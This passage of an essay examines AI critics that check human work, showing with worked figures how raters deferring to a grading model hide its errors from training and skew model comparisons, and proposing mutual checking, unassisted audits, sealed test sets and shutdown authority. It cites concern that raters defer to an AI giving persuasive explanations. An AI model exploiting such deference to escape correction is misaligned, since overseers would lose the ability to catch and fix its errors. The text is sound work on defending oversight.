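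Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe and gets 900 right. A rater grades the same answers alone and gets 850 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 220 answers. The software shows the rater these 220, and the rater switches to the model's grade in 60% of them, at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong.

| | Rater alone | Rater after seeing the model's objections |
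|---|---|---|
| Rater's grades that are right | 850 | 880 |
| Grades on which rater and model agree | 780 | 912 |
| Model's 100 errors that the rater's grades expose | 85 | 34 |

The rater's grades have become more accurate, which makes the practice tempting, but they now expose only 34 of the model's errors. Training the model on these grades would reward the other 66 errors as correct answers.

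The revised grades also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model is also right about 900 answers, and its errors are independent of the first model's and the rater's. The two models are equally accurate, and both score 78% against the rater's original grades. Against the revised grades, the first model scores 91.2% and the second 80.4%. A developer can prevent this by storing every rater's first grade and using only those grades to test the model that criticised the raters.

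A hospital makes the same mistake if it judges its critic by how often clinicians end up agreeing with it. AI graders can add to the error, as they may have done in Nairobi, where their ratings showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, acknowledges that raters may always defer to an AI that "spoon-feeds" them an answer with a persuasive explanation, in which case the developer loses the benefit of having people involved.

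### When the AI has the better record

An organisation may decide to follow the AI in every disagreement because it is right more often. In the example, this would raise the share of correct grades to 90%, but it would also discard the rater's correct grade in 85 of the 220 disagreements. The organisation would also lose a way to notice the model getting worse. If an update cut the model's accuracy to 80%, the rater would object more often and a larger share of the objections would be right, but nobody would be counting them.

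An AI that is more accurate than people on average can still be less accurate on some cases, so a manager who looks only at the averages may overrule people where they are most useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and paid raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

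### Why refusing AI criticism also does harm

A professional who rejects good criticism to stay independent puts their own skill ahead of the patient's care. Budzyń and colleagues note that about a quarter of endoscopists fall short of the recommended adenoma detection rate, and that the rate was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI across 20 randomised trials. Even if weakened control groups account for part of that difference, the software probably found adenomas in some patients that would otherwise have been missed. In the example of the rater, accepting the model's objections produced 30 more correct grades. If those grades had been diagnoses, few patients would have wanted their doctor to ignore the objections to get better statistics about the AI.

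Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) likewise prefer the term "skill reallocation", because an endoscopist who puts less effort into spotting polyps can put more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads.

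Chehade's example works because surgeons could judge the new methods by how their patients fared, without relying on the old skill. A lender can similarly let some skills lapse if repayments will reveal a bad model. A court has no comparable result to check against, so its judges must remain able to explain why a sentence should differ from the prediction.

AI help can also make people better checkers. Jain and colleagues gave the raters of the difficult sentences several kinds of assistance. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and quotations from sources helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But once the raters had more practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them worse at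 the task.

### What makes the checking mutual

Mutual checking allows a finding against the AI, whereas reversed oversight leaves only the professional's answer open to question. In mutual checking, the professional and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's, as far as the work allows. Someone who wasn't involved then settles important disagreements using evidence that neither of them produced, such as a repeat scan. If the AI was wrong, its operators rewrite its instructions or stop it from raising that kind of flag, and the disagreement doesn't count against the professional's record.

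An organisation can test whether its staff are also checking the AI by looking for flags that were withdrawn because staff objected. If it can list hundreds of errors that staff corrected after the AI flagged them, but no withdrawn flags, then the AI is probably checking staff without being checked itself. The AI might instead be very accurate, but the organisation could know that only from tests the AI did not help mark.

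### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct way to find out whether professionals are keeping their skills is to have them decide some cases without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. But turning the AI off can harm patients. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. If Penda turned it off for 5% of 1,000 daily visits, its clinicians would make three or four more treatment errors a day. Practice on past cases avoids this harm and takes only staff time, but people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

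These audits work better for groups than for individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations from before it introduced the AI and 820 from after. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged 76 each across both periods combined. The hospital also has to compare cases of similar difficulty. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that harder cases tend to get more AI support, so heavy users can look less skilled simply because their cases were harder.

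Someone should also review cases that the critic did not flag, because this is the only way to find errors that it shares with the staff. How long this takes depends on how common those errors are. In the earlier example of 400 consultations, two of the 344 that the critic left unflagged contained a fault. A reviewer would read 172 notes for each fault found, which takes almost 29 hours at ten minutes a note. In Nairobi, where physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits rated green, the same reviewer would find one every half hour on average. The EDPS warns that reviewing a sample of cases comes too late for the people whose cases went wrong, and does nothing for those outside the sample. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

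For the most serious decisions, two people can review the same case. If they work separately, the organisation gets two independent judgements but pays for two full reviews. Showing the second reviewer the first one's conclusion saves time, though it may sway their judgement.

People who chose the critic or wrote its instructions should not be the ones who test it, since they have a reason to find that it works. Outside auditors cost money and need access to confidential records. A second model from another developer is cheaper, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the two models may well make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, but a human reviewer can use their disagreements to choose which cases to read.

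The organisation must test the staff as well as the software. Airport security systems unpredictably insert fake weapons into X-ray images, then immediately show screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could plant incorrect flags in past cases, as in the proposed trial of override rules. It should not do so in live care, because a doctor might act on one before anyone revealed the test.

A record of cases where staff were right to override the critic shows where it is weak and which staff can correct it. The record is expensive to keep because a specialist who hasn't seen the flag must judge each case, and judging by outcomes instead would reintroduce hindsight bias. The specialist should also judge a sample of the flags that staff obeyed. Otherwise, the record will omit sound decisions that staff abandoned after a flag, and the critic will look better as staff defer to it more often.

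Somebody also needs the power to turn the critic off. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That authority is of little use if the work can't continue without the system. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, says in Tanner's report that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital can practise by working without its critic for a day, though work will be slower and some errors will be missed. It should also agree in advance what rate of false flags will trigger a shutdown, and give the decision to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings the critic was supposed to bring.

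Finally, the organisation has to repeat its tests whenever the developer updates the model. It can keep a sealed set of cases that specialists judged before the critic was in use, so the critic couldn't have influenced their answers. If two specialists each spend ten minutes per case on 300 cases, the set takes 100 hours to build, but the organisation can reuse it for every update. As guidelines change, it will have to replace some cases with new ones, judged by specialists who haven't seen the critic's opinion. The contract should require the developer to announce updates and keep the old version available until the new one passes. Staff need retesting even when the software stays the same, because Jain and colleagues' raters responded differently to the same kind of help once they had more practice.
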